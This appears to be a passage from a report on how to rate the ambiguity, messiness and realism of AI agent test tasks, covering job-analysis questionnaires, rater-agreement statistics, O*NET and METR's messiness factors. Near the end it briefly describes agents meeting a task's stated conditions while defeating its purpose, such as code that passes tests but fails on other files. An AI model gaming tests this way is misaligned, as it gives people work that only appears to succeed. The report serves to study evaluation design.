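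Another problem is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* tested the questionnaire on 540 people in five samples and found this bias in the ambiguity responses but not the conflict responses. This is probably because people may seem incompetent if they admit that they don't know their responsibilities, but can blame incompatible requests on someone else. People who write test tasks have a similar reason to rate their own instructions as clear.

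### Methods, scheduling and performance criteria

The questionnaire by Rizzo and colleagues also combines several topics into one score. Its ambiguity items include how much authority people have, whether they divide their time properly and what others expect of them. Someone can be sure about one of these and unsure about the rest.

Breaugh and Colihan (1994), in *Measuring facets of job ambiguity*, split ambiguity into three facets and gathered evidence on their reliability and validity in four studies. Each facet has three items:

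- Work methods: whether people know how to do the work, including which procedures to use.
- Scheduling: whether they know when to do each part of the job and in what order.
- Performance criteria: whether they know what their supervisor considers acceptable work.

All nine items describe clarity, so a difference between positive and negative wording can't explain why the facets separate. But someone who tends to agree with statements will still appear to have a clear job on all three facets, and people can exaggerate how well they understand their work.

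Other evidence counts against using a single score. Sawyer measured goal clarity and process clarity among 402 mental health workers in two organizations, and a two-factor model fitted their answers better than a one-factor model. Process clarity resembles Breaugh and Colihan's work methods facet, but goal clarity differs slightly from knowing the performance criteria. A worker may know that the goal is a correct monthly report without knowing whether the manager will accept figures rounded to the nearest thousand. In the messy task, even the goal is in doubt, because the customer may need an explanation and not a new report. Breaugh and Colihan's facets don't directly cover doubt about the goal, so a rater who used only their scale could miss an important part of the ambiguity.

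### Ill-structured problems

These questionnaires record how clear a job seems to the person who holds it. Psychologists who studied problem solving looked for ambiguity in the problem itself. In the 1960s Walter Reitman analyzed what a composer said while thinking aloud and writing a fugue. Reitman used "constraint" for anything that helps to define a problem, and the composer began with hardly any. The main one was that the result be a fugue, which was an "open constraint" because it was incompletely specified. The composer added the others while working, for example by dividing the fugue into sections and the sections into themes. "The monthly report is wrong" is also an open constraint, because it doesn't specify what is wrong.

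Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, builds on Reitman's analysis. Simon doesn't think that anyone can define a well-structured problem formally, but lists six characteristics that such problems have to some extent:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state that might come up in between.
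3. The solver can represent every possible move from one state to another, including moves that are worth considering but turn out not to be allowed.
4. The solver can represent any knowledge it might acquire about the problem.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, its representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

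The tidy task has the first characteristic and nearly has several others. The messy task lacks the first and probably the fifth, since nobody can predict exactly how a customer will react to an email.

Very few problems have all six. Even proving a theorem in formal logic can fall short, because a good solver may borrow an idea from another proof or reason about the logic from outside, and nobody can list such resources in advance. Choosing one chess move can be well structured if a program just picks the move with the highest estimated value. Playing a whole game is not well structured, because moves have consequences that the player can't undo and the opponent's replies keep changing the problem.

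Simon finds the same pattern in larger projects. An architect who starts with a budget and a vague request for a house does not have a well-structured problem, but designing the heating system is fairly well structured once the architect has fixed the materials and the indoor temperature. Simon also quotes an account of how the British navy designed battleships, in which some fourteen departments helped settle the final details. Each group of experts had a fairly clear problem, but the whole process had none of the six characteristics, and the hardest stage came when the departments' requirements clashed.

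A benchmark made of such pieces could therefore copy each one faithfully and still leave out the work of dividing up the project and reconciling the results. The tidy task may be part of the messy one, because if the customer turns out to be right, the worker may end up with a known fault in a known function.

Simon concludes that problems become well structured only "in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". People who write test tasks do this preparation when they choose the files, specify the output and write the tests. Solving a prepared problem still takes work. Simon and Allen Newell had already argued that otherwise someone given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem. A programmer who has repaired one export function, for example, still has to find the fault in the next. But Simon accepts that much of the effort goes into structuring problems,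 and a task that has already been structured doesn't measure that effort.

### Does the boundary depend on the solver?

Simon also argues that there is no fixed boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, because the boundary depends on the solver's power. How much computation is practicable varies with the computer. A solver with a large memory can also change its view of a problem as it recalls relevant facts, so a problem may appear ill structured to it when there is a lot of relevant knowledge to recall. Simon wanted to show that computers could handle ill-structured problems without a fundamentally new mechanism. More than forty years later, *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* supported the view that the same principles apply to all problems, but added that they apply differently as problems become more ill structured.

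If Simon is right, a rater can't say how ill structured a task is without specifying who will do it. An experienced support worker may recognize the customer's complaint at once as the usual confusion between gross and net sales, while a newcomer may not know where to start. Ratings of ambiguity would then overlap with ratings of difficulty.

Some kinds of ambiguity depend less on the solver than others. A more powerful solver needs less guidance about methods because it can work out or remember more of them. But if two figures look equally odd and the customer hasn't said which one is wrong, even a powerful solver can't know which one the customer meant unless someone asks. Whether the instructions include a definite standard for success also doesn't depend on the solver. A rater could therefore judge the ambiguity of goals and performance criteria mainly from the task materials, but would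 have to judge the ambiguity of methods for a particular kind of worker, such as a competent programmer who is new to the company.

### Job complexity, problem solving and autonomy

Two widely used questionnaires measure related features of whole jobs. One, Hackman and Oldham's Job Diagnostic Survey (1975), was meant to show how to make jobs more motivating. The theory behind it, as Kiggundu (1983) summarizes it, predicts that employees whose jobs have more of five core characteristics will be more satisfied and effective, and less likely to be absent or leave. These characteristics are skill variety, task identity (doing a whole piece of work), task significance, autonomy and feedback.

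None of the five is job complexity or problem solving. The closest items come under skill variety, such as whether the job requires complex or high-level skills. Autonomy is the freedom to schedule the work and choose the procedures. Hackman and Oldham combine all five in a motivating potential score:

MPS = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

A job rated 6 for autonomy and 2 for feedback gets the same overall score as one rated 3 and 4, if the other ratings match. Yet the worker in the first job has more freedom and finds out less often whether the work is good.

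The Work Design Questionnaire, which Morgeson and Humphrey published in 2006, measures 21 characteristics and has separate scales for job complexity and problem solving. They tested it on 540 people in 243 jobs. The job complexity items concern whether the tasks are simple and uncomplicated and whether the worker does only one thing at a time. All of these items describe an easy job and are reverse-scored, so the scale is open to the same objection about wording that critics raised against the role ambiguity scale. Morgeson and Humphrey also define complex tasks partly as difficult ones, so the scale doesn't separate complexity from difficulty.

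Their problem-solving scale comes closer to measuring ambiguity. It covers problems with no obvious correct answer, problems the worker hasn't met before, and the need for creative or unique solutions. An outside rater could judge fairly well whether a task has an obvious correct answer. Whether the problem is new depends on the worker, and for an AI agent it may depend on training data the rater can't see.

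Morgeson and Humphrey divide autonomy into scheduling, decisions and methods, which resembles Breaugh and Colihan's division of ambiguity. The two concepts differ because autonomy is permission to choose and ambiguity is lack of clarity. The tidy task lets the agent choose its methods but not the standard, which is perfectly clear. A worker can also have little autonomy and a lot of ambiguity, for instance when a manager insists on a company procedure that nobody can find.

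### Rating the tidy and messy tasks

The table gives illustrative ratings, from 1 to 5, for a competent programmer who is new to the company. Higher numbers mean more exceptions (Perrow's term, used here for surprises during the task), lower analyzability or more ambiguity. The last two columns contain a paraphrase of a typical questionnaire item and notes on whether someone could use it to rate agent tasks.

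| Dimension | Tidy task | Messy task | Typical item | Use with agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 1 | 4 | My tasks are the same from day to day (reversed) | Presupposes an employee with a continuing job; ask about surprises within the task |
| Low analyzability | 2 | 3 | There is an understandable sequence of steps for my work (reversed) | Usable with small changes |
| Ambiguity about work methods | 2 | 3 | I know which procedures to use (reversed) | Usable if the rater knows what kind of worker to imagine |
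| Ambiguity about scheduling | 1 | 2 | I know when to do each part of my job (reversed) | Presupposes an employee with several duties; ask whether the order and deadline are clear |
| Ambiguity about performance criteria | 1 | 5 | I know what my supervisor considers acceptable (reversed) | Presupposes a supervisor; ask whether the task materials make clear what a good result is |

Some items have no useful equivalent for an agent's task. For example, McGraw Hill's version of the role questionnaire includes an item on whether people feel certain how their employer will evaluate them for a raise or promotion. An agent has no career in the company, and a rater who answered for an imaginary employee would be describing the company's personnel policy rather than the task.

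The messy task averages 3.3 on the three kinds of ambiguity, mostly because its performance criteria are unclear. The company might also ask an agent to make the reporting program ten times faster without changing its output, and supply a test that checks both. The criteria for this task are completely clear, so they score 1. Nobody knows whether any method will work, so that might score 5. Nobody knows which ideas to try first or how long to spend on each, so that might score 4. The average is again 3.3, but talking to the customer could remove most of the ambiguity in the messy task and wouldn't help the agent speed up the program.

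## How is agreement between raters measured, and how well do people agree about jobs?

One competent rater might give the messy task a 4 out of 5 for surprises, and another might give it a 2. Such ratings can help compare tests with real work only if they depend more on the task than on the person rating it. Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same task the same score. Inter-rater reliability is how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between tasks rather than between raters.

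Raters can be perfectly reliable in one sense without ever agreeing. If one rater scores four tasks 2, 3, 4 and 5 for realism, and a stricter rater scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they never give a task the same score, but they put the tasks in the same order and the same distance apart. That is enough for picking the most realistic task, but not for a rule that admits only tasks scoring 4 or more, because the stricter rater would admit one task and the other would admit two.

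### Yes-or-no features

Some features are either present or absent, such as whether a single mistake can ruin an attempt beyond repair. The obvious statistic is the percentage of tasks on which two raters agree, but this misleads when the feature is rare. Here is how two raters might judge 100 tasks:

| | B marks the feature | B doesn't mark it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks the feature | 2 | 3 | 5 |
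| A doesn't mark it | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 94% of the tasks, but on only two of the eight where at least one of them marked the feature. A third person who never marked anything, even one who hadn't read the tasks, would agree with A on 95%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

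κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if each rater made the same number of marks at random. In the example, the chance that both would mark a task is 0.05 × 0.05, and the chance that neither would is 0.95 × 0.95. These add up to 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is the score for the person who never marks anything.

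Kappa is hard to compare between features because it depends on how common they are. If A and B had each marked 50 tasks, 47 of them the same, they would still agree on 94% of tasks, but kappa would be 0.88. Kappa is also unstable for rare features. If three of their five marks had matched instead of two, kappa would have been 0.58. Reports of kappa for a rare feature should therefore include the four counts used to calculate it.

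Kappa in its basic form needs two raters who both judge every task. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same task, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. For a yes-or-no feature, disagreement means that two ratings differ, and alpha for the example is again 0.37.

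Alpha also suits rating scales, because the researcher can choose how much each disagreement counts. If differences are squared, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Basic kappa counts the two equally, so it is a poor choice for scales unless the researcher adds weights.

### Rating scales

The within-group agreement index, r_wg, gives a separate result for each task, so it can identify the tasks that raters disagree about. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, explains the usual formula:

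r_wg = 1 − S² / σ²

S² is the variance of the ratings, and σ² is the variance expected from random answers. If random raters choose every point on the scale equally often, σ² is (A² − 1) / 12, where A is the number of points. For a five-point scale, this is 2. Ratings of 4, 4, 5 and 5 have a variance of 0.33, which gives an index of 0.83.

If four raters answer 1, 1, 5 and 5, the variance is 5.33 and the index is −1.67. Some guidance recommends replacing negative values with zero, but O'Neill points out that this throws away information. A zero would suggest that the raters answered at random, when they actually split into two groups. Two of them might think a missing set of tests is realistic, while the other two think it is a fault in the task.

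The assumption about random answers is weak because people often use only part of a scale. If raters tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 without looking at the task, the variance would average 0.25 and the index would be about 0.88. A variant called a_wg instead compares the variance with the largest variance possible for that average score. However, with four raters and a five-point scale, a_wg can't be interpreted when the average is above 4 or below 2.

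The version for questionnaires with several items can mislead even more. Suppose the variance on each item averages 1.5, which gives an index of 0.25 for a single item. A ten-item questionnaire with the same average variance scores 0.77. Raters may therefore appear to agree well about a task while disagreeing about most of the questions.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, describes a whole set of tasks. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the tasks:

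ICC = σ²(tasks) / (σ²(tasks) + σ²(error))

This version ignores differences in how strict raters are overall. A version for absolute agreement adds the variance between raters to the denominator. For the two raters who always differ by one point, the ICC is 1 for consistency and 0.77 for absolute agreement. Both versions suit ratings on a scale. A published figure means little unless the researcher says which version it is.

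### High agreement with low reliability

If a panel rates fifty tasks, all copied from real requests, and gives almost every task a 4 or a 5, r_wg will be high for each task. The ICC may still be close to zero, because the tasks hardly differ and most of the remaining variation comes from the raters.

For O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, eight trained analysts rate how important each of 52 abilities is in an occupation. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, report the same standard error, 0.13 points, for selective attention (concentrating without being distracted) and static strength (the force needed to lift or push things). But the ICC for the analysts' average rating is 0.62 for selective attention and 0.98 for static strength.

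The reason is that occupations differ much less in their ratings for selective attention than for static strength. The standard error equals the standard deviation of the occupations' average ratings multiplied by √(1 − ICC), which implies a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points for selective attention and roughly 0.9 for static strength. An error of 0.13 can therefore easily change the order of occupations on selective attention, but it would rarely make a desk job look as physically demanding as a removals job.

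An ICC therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the raters. An evaluator could raise it by adding fifty obviously artificial puzzles to the company's fifty requests, even though the raters would be no better at judging the requests. Readers could notice this more easily if the evaluator published an agreement index and the spread of scores alongside the ICC.

### Averaging several raters

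Averaging helps because raters' individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability of one, r:

Rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula for the reliability of a panel's average rating has the same form as the one for a questionnaire's internal consistency, with raters in place of items. For selective attention, a single analyst's reliability is 0.17, so the reliability of eight analysts is 8 × 0.17 / (1 + 7 × 0.17), or 0.62. Each additional analyst improves reliability by less as the panel grows. For information ordering, the ability to arrange things according to a rule, one analyst's reliability is 0.38 and eight analysts reach 0.83, but another eight would add only about 0.08.

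A researcher could thus correctly report the reliability of the same ratings as 0.38 or 0.83. The higher figure applies only to the average of all eight raters, and the lower one is what to expect from a single analyst. The number of raters a new realism scale needs depends on the single-rater figure.

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all error as one quantity. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed, separates it by source. If several people rate every task on two occasions, a researcher can estimate how much of the variance in ratings comes from real differences between tasks, how much from raters disagreeing about particular tasks, how much from changes between occasions, and how much remains unexplained.

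These estimates show where extra effort would help most. Suppose the variance is 1.0 for differences between tasks, 0.6 for disagreement between raters about particular tasks, 0.1 for changes between occasions and 0.3 unexplained. The reliability of one rating by one person is then 1 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3), or 0.50. Asking the same person twice halves the occasion and unexplained variances and raises reliability to 0.56. Asking two people once each halves the disagreement and unexplained variances and raises it to 0.65, so adding a second rater would be the better use of money.

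Few people have time to rate every task in a large benchmark, so different people often rate different tasks. If a lenient person rates the customer's complaint and a strict person rates the export repair, the complaint may look more realistic for that reason alone. When the same people rate every task, their strictness affects all the tasks equally and doesn't change the order.

Putka and colleagues proposed an estimator for the cases in between in *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* (2008):

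G(q,k) = σ²(tasks) / (σ²(tasks) + q × σ²(raters) + σ²(error) / k)

Here k is the number of raters per task, and σ²(raters) is the variance in how strict they are. The multiplier q depends on how many raters the tasks share. It is 0 when the same people rate every task and 1/k when no two tasks share a rater. If each task has two raters and every pair of tasks shares one rater, q is 1/4.

If the variances are 1.0 for tasks, 0.4 for rater strictness and 1.0 for error, two raters per task give a reliability of 0.67 when the same two rate every task, 0.63 when any two tasks share one rater, and 0.59 when no tasks share a rater. In Putka and colleagues' simulations, the estimator was at least as precise as the usual ones under every condition tested. Its advantage grew when tasks shared more raters and when raters differed more in strictness.

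### How reliably do people describe jobs?

Job analysis, the systematic description and rating of a job's tasks and demands, offers decades of evidence about how well these methods work in practice. Employers use it to decide whom to hire, how to train workers and what to pay. The standard reference for its reliability, Dierdorff and Wilson's *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (2003), combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies.

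Average inter-rater reliability was 0.77 for specific tasks, such as cleaning teeth with a particular tool, and 0.61 for broad activities, such as supervising other people. People therefore seem to judge specific statements more consistently. But 100 of the 119 estimates for specific tasks came from people who hold the job, while 86 of the 95 for broad activities came from professional job analysts. The studies also differed in how many raters and items they used.

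Dierdorff and Wilson used the Spearman-Brown formula to adjust the reliability estimates to the same number of raters and items. With 5 raters and 100 items, reliability was slightly lower for specific tasks (0.31) than for broad activities (0.38). With 25 raters and 300 items, it was higher for specific tasks (0.73) than for broad activities (0.65). The advantage of specific statements is therefore less certain than the overall averages suggest, at least for small panels.

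The adjustment also reverses the ranking of the people who did the rating. These are the figures for specific tasks:

| Who rated the tasks | Average before adjustment | 5 raters, 100 items | 25 raters, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Supervisors, trainers and other technical experts | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trained analysts | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Incumbents look best before the adjustment, probably because those studies could survey hundreds of them. After the adjustment, five trained analysts do better than twenty-five incumbents. The figures for analysts and experts are less certain because they come from only ten and nine estimates, respectively. The adjustment also assumes that raters are interchangeable, which is doubtful when some have done the job for twenty years and others for two months.

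Reliability also depended on the type of question. With 5 raters and 100 items, it was 0.43 for ratings of how important a task is and 0.37 for how difficult it is, but 0.29 for how often people do it and 0.23 for how much time it takes. This is surprising, since frequency and time seem more factual than importance. One possible explanation is that people with the same job title spend their time differently but agree on what matters.

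Raters aren't entirely consistent with themselves, either. When they described the same job twice, on average six and a half weeks apart, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.69. Jobs rarely change much in that time, so most of the inconsistency presumably comes from the raters.

DuVernet, Dierdorff and Wilson (2015), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Work Analysis Data*, later examined 19 features of job analyses across 205 articles. The type of statement rated, the method of collecting ratings, the scale and the purpose of the analysis all had strong associations with the results. Who supplied the ratings had fewer strong associations. Hiring trained analysts may therefore help little if the questions are poor or the raters have a stake in the answers.

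### Error or a different job?

Raters can disagree about a job without either being wrong, because two people with the title "support engineer" may have different duties, especially if they are free to organize their own work. Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, consider the problem of separating such differences from mistakes intractable. They cite many studies that compared ratings from people who differed in age, experience, education or job performance. The results were mixed, and any differences tended to be small. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. For example, experienced workers may give different ratings because they see the same job differently or because they have different assignments.

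Raters of a test task can all examine the same instructions, files and grading program, which should help them agree. But they may still disagree about how realistic the task is, because they may compare it with different kinds of work. The messy task might seem implausible to someone from a bank where every change needs tests and two approvals, but typical to someone from a five-person startup. Telling raters which kind of company and job to imagine would remove this source of disagreement, but the ratings would then apply only to that kind of work.

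### How O*NET collects its ratings

O*NET covers more than 900 occupations and divides the rating between two groups. Workers in each occupation rate their tasks, general activities, knowledge and working conditions, because they know the work firsthand. Trained analysts rate abilities and skills, because they understand these concepts better and have less reason to exaggerate. The analysts don't do the jobs, so they rely on detailed information about each occupation.

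Eight analysts rate each ability on two scales, importance and level. Importance runs from 1, "not important", to 5, "extremely important". According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), the level scale also has behavioral anchors, which are short descriptions of work at particular points on the scale. If at least six of the eight analysts give an ability the lowest importance score, O*NET marks its level rating as not relevant, as it does for peripheral vision in tax preparers. O*NET also recommends withholding an average when its standard error exceeds 0.51 points. In the latest round, which covered 78 occupations, the standard error exceeded that limit for 11 of the 4,056 level ratings and none of the importance ratings.

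Burgoyne and Reeder calculate reliability in two ways. The first measures whether analysts agree on the order of the 52 abilities within an occupation, and the median is 0.98. This figure is less impressive because many of the comparisons are easy. For example, a historian clearly needs to understand written text more than to bend quickly and repeatedly.

The more demanding calculation measures whether analysts agree on the order of occupations for a single ability. The median is 0.93 for importance and 0.95 for level, again for averages of eight people. For one analyst's importance ratings, the median is a little over 0.6. Analysts tend to agree more about physical abilities than mental ones. The single-analyst figure is 0.83 for static strength, but 0.57 for deductive reasoning and 0.48 for problem sensitivity, the ability to notice that something is wrong or likely to go wrong. Most of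 the features that distinguish the messy task from the tidy one are closer to problem sensitivity than to static strength, so agreement between raters of agent tasks will probably be toward the lower end.

The analysts' judgments also aren't fully independent, because when O*NET updates an occupation, they can see the average ratings from an earlier round. Burgoyne and Reeder suggest that agreement dips slightly in rounds with more new occupations because the analysts have no earlier averages to consult. Seeing the earlier averages saves time and keeps the database stable, but it makes the analysts agree more whether or not the earlier ratings were right.

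High reliability can't make up for an unclear question. Handel (2016), in *The O-NET content model*, praises the size and sampling of O*NET's surveys but finds many of their concepts, questions and response options vague or too complex. O*NET's scores do mostly correlate with wages in sensible ways, which is some evidence that they measure real features of work.

### Where errors come from

Morgeson and Campion list sixteen social and cognitive processes that could make job ratings inaccurate. The social processes arise from other people's expectations or the rater's wish to look good, and the cognitive ones from the limits and biases of human thinking. The examples here apply their list to rating test tasks.

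| Source of error | How it might affect a rating |
|---|---|
| **Social** | |
| Conformity pressure | A rater changes a 2 to a 4 because the rest of the panel chose 4 |
| Extremity shift | Raters who each lean toward "realistic" discuss the task and settle on "very realistic" |
| Motivation loss | Members of a large panel leave the careful reading to one another |
| Impression management | The task's author rates it as realistic in order to look competent |
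| Social desirability | A programmer claims that real projects always have thorough tests |
| Demand effects | Raters guess which result the researchers hope for |
| **Cognitive** | |
| Information overload | A rater skims a repository that is too large to read |
| Heuristics | A rater judges how common a complaint is by how easily an example comes to mind |
| Categorization | A rater sees the words "bug report" and scores a typical bug repair |
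| Carelessness | A rater gives every task a 4 |
| Extraneous information | A rater gives a higher score because a famous company supplied the task |
| Inadequate information | A rater never sees how the grading works |
| Order and contrast effects | A task looks messier after ten tidy ones |
| Halo | Realistic instructions lead a rater to score the tools and grading higher too |
| Leniency and severity | One rater scores everything a point higher than the others do |
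| Method effects | Two answers match because the questions have the same format |

The list contains more hypotheses than findings. Morgeson and Campion took most of their evidence from other fields and didn't try to estimate how large each effect is in job analysis. Some of the evidence for social effects comes from assessment centers, where a panel watches job candidates do exercises and then agrees on scores. In one study, when three assessors had separately given a candidate the same score, the panel adopted it 81% of the time if it was the top score of 5, but only 61% of the time if it was a middling 3, so extreme opinions seem to have carried extra weight.

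Discussion can also raise the salary that ratings imply. In another study, groups rated the value of a job either by reaching a consensus or by the Delphi technique, in which people revise their own ratings after seeing a summary of everyone else's. The consensus ratings implied a salary of $29,540, and the Delphi ratings implied $28,600.

Morgeson and Campion expect incumbents to be the most open to social influence, because they often have low status in meetings and little interest in the rating exercise. Supervisors should be less likely to conform or lose interest, but discussion may still push them toward extreme ratings. Analysts should be the least affected, since they are outsiders and rating jobs is their main work. When pay is at stake, incumbents have a reason to be attentive, but also a reason to make their jobs sound harder.

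These predictions only loosely fit Dierdorff and Wilson's adjusted figures. Conformity raises agreement, so if incumbents conformed more than other raters, their reliability should have been higher than it was. Real differences between incumbents' jobs may have lowered agreement by more than conformity raised it.

### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

Averaging removes only the errors that raters make independently. If all of them share an error, its variance remains however many people join the panel:

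σ²(error in the average) = σ²(shared) + σ²(individual) / k

With a shared variance of 0.5 and an individual variance of 1.0, the total falls from 1.5 with one rater to 0.625 with eight, but adding raters can't bring it below 0.5. Reliability statistics can't detect the shared part. If it differs from task to task, they count it as a real difference between the tasks.

Eight raters might judge the messy task from a written description that mentions a colleague who can answer questions, and all give it a high score for realism. In the test itself, the colleague is a program that replies to any message with the name of the faulty figure. The raters worked carefully and independently, but they all scored the task too high because the description left out how the colleague replies.

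Shared beliefs can also lead raters to agree on an inaccurate description of a job, even if they never meet to discuss it. Morgeson and Campion report job analysts' concern that when an organization adopts teamwork as a slogan, its job descriptions overstate how much teamwork the work involves. Asking more employees of the same organization would make the result look more certain without correcting it.

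Choosing experts with different backgrounds may expose such errors, but it will usually reduce agreement. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes panels of US Army and Navy experts who disagreed substantially about which tasks in a job were important. It raises the concern that experts' choices may reflect the work they supervised most recently. A panel from a single unit might have agreed much more but missed more of the job.

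A stronger check compares ratings with information from another source. For 124 tasks in a Navy radio operator's job, operators rated how complicated each task was, and supervisors separately rated how often people got it wrong. The two ratings correlated at 0.43. A moderate correlation is about what one would expect if both groups were describing something real, since people also get simpler tasks wrong. But both ratings are opinions, and records of actual mistakes would have been better evidence.

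Few studies have tested the validity of job analysis. Dierdorff and Wilson had hoped to combine studies of validity as well as reliability, but found too few on validity. They suggest that either nobody had done the studies, or the results were poor and researchers did not publish them.

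## What does METR's messiness score measure, and what did it find?

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues tried to measure some of what METR's own tasks leave out. They had read transcripts of failed attempts and noticed that agents struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to search for information. In one task, a nearby file explained an unfamiliar programming interface, but even successful agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after getting an error. Two of the hardest tasks for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", required agents to work out a hidden function while probing it sparingly.

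Such tasks seemed messier than the others, and real work seemed messier still. Kwa and colleagues therefore listed 16 features that they thought might make real tasks harder than METR's and affect how well agents do. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

### The sixteen factors

The table paraphrases METR's definitions and shows how the tidy and messy tasks score on each factor. The groups are not METR's. A 1 means the factor is present, a 0 means it is absent, and a question mark means a reasonable rater could choose either.

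| Group | Factor | Present if | Tidy | Messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the task | Real-life source | The task comes from a real problem or stands for a whole real task, and nobody has cut it down to an easier piece | ? | 1 |
| | Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty | 0 | 0 |
| Consequences of error | Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out | 0 | 0 |
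| | Not easily resettable | The agent would struggle to get back to the starting point | 0 | ? |
| | Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak professional might well do permanent damage early on | 0 | ? |
| Changing environment | Dynamic environment | Things that matter change even if the agent does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| | Difficult counterfactuals | The agent can't easily tell which effects it caused | 0 | 0 |
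| Unclear scoring | Not purely automatic scoring | A program can't do all the scoring | 0 | 1 |
| | Implicit requirements | A useless answer could meet the stated conditions, and the scoring checks for this | 0 | 1 |
| | Unstated scoring criteria | Not knowing how the scoring works leaves the agent unsure what to do | 0 | 1 |
| | No means of checking | The task gives the agent no way to check its answer along the way | 0 | 1 |
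| Information | Information seeking | The agent has to find out things it couldn't be expected to know | ? | 1 |
| Other agents | Exploited weaknesses | Opponents take advantage of poor play | 0 | 0 |
| | Real-time coordination | The agent has to coordinate with others, or run several processes at once | 0 | ? |
| Changes to the agent | Self-modification | The agent has to alter itself or make itself a new tool | 0 | 0 |
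| | Self-improvement | The agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks | 0 | 0 |

The tidy task scores between 0 and 2, and the messy task between 6 and 9.

Several factors are defined more narrowly than their names suggest. For irreversible mistakes, the rater imagines someone who is new to the task and at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field. The factor is present if that person has more than a 20% chance of making a mistake, in the first half of their time, that permanently lowers the score they could get. On the messy task, a worker who immediately emails the customer that the report is fine makes such a mistake, because the email can't be taken back. The same email wouldn't count if the worker investigated first and wrote at the end, so the rater has to guess whether the worker is more likely to write early or late.

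The limited resource has to be something the agent can't easily replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses. Using it wisely also has to matter more than managing ordinary limits on time and cost. An example of a task with difficult counterfactuals is speeding up a network of computers that occasionally slows down or fails for reasons the instructions don't mention. After a failure, the agent can't easily tell whether its own changes caused it.

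Unexplained scoring adds a point only if knowing how the task is scored could change what an agent does. For instance, an agent may have to trade speed against accuracy without knowing how much each will count. Kwa and colleagues give an example of a task that doesn't get the point, which is asking how many days there were in March 2022. Nobody would answer differently if the instructions explained the scoring.

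METR's "implicit generalizability" factor covers answers that follow the instructions but defeat their purpose. For example, an agent asked to train a good small language model might reach the required accuracy with a model that takes a minute to produce each word fragment. A task has this factor only if a program or a person checks for such answers. The tidy task lacks it because the tests wouldn't catch code that produces exactly the output they expect but fails on every other file. If the company also had a programmer review the repair, the task would gain a point for this factor and probably another because the scoring would no longer be automatic.

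The tidy task has two question marks because METR's wording is loose. Repairing one function could be a whole task or a simplified piece of a larger one. The agent also can't know in advance what is in the repository, but if that counted as information seeking, nearly every task would involve it. METR's own example, probing the behavior of an unfamiliar system, suggests a stricter reading.

### A count of obstacles

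The score is closer to a count of expected obstacles than to a measure of realism. Only the first factor in the table directly concerns whether the task resembles real work, and it has no more weight than any other. Adding an opponent who tries to break the export function would raise the tidy task's score but make the task less like most programming jobs.

The list also omits ways in which real work can be easier than a test. The colleague in the messy task is realistic and helpful, but can only raise the messiness score, because working with a colleague requires coordination.

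Other omissions make the score too low for some kinds of work. No factor covers the context that experienced employees have. A repair that takes a maintainer five minutes and a newcomer all morning could score 0. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects that METR chose tasks that need little context and then gave its human experts equally little. That makes the comparison fair, but most software development depends on context, and people probably benefit from having it. The score also has no factor for whether the agent has to look at a screen. In the January 2026 note, METR reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software and research tasks, partly because the models saw poorly. That gap is probably larger than any the messiness factors explain.

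The messiness score measures doubt about the goal only indirectly. The main problem in the messy task is that nobody knows whether the report is wrong, and the closest factor in the score is unstated scoring criteria. A task with a clear goal but secret weights for two scoring criteria would get the same point.

### What the score predicted

Two of METR's contractors and one researcher labeled the tasks in HCAST and in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that people spent eight hours each on. They didn't label METR's shortest tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The messy task would therefore be at or near the top of METR's range, although an experienced support worker might consider it routine. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending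 on the details.

Longer tasks tend to be harder for agents, so Kwa and colleagues compared messiness with what they call excess success:

excess success = observed success rate − success rate predicted from the task's length

If an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts at a task instead of the predicted 50%, its excess success is −20 percentage points. On HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness was associated with excess success about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks (R² = 0.25, a correlation of about −0.5).

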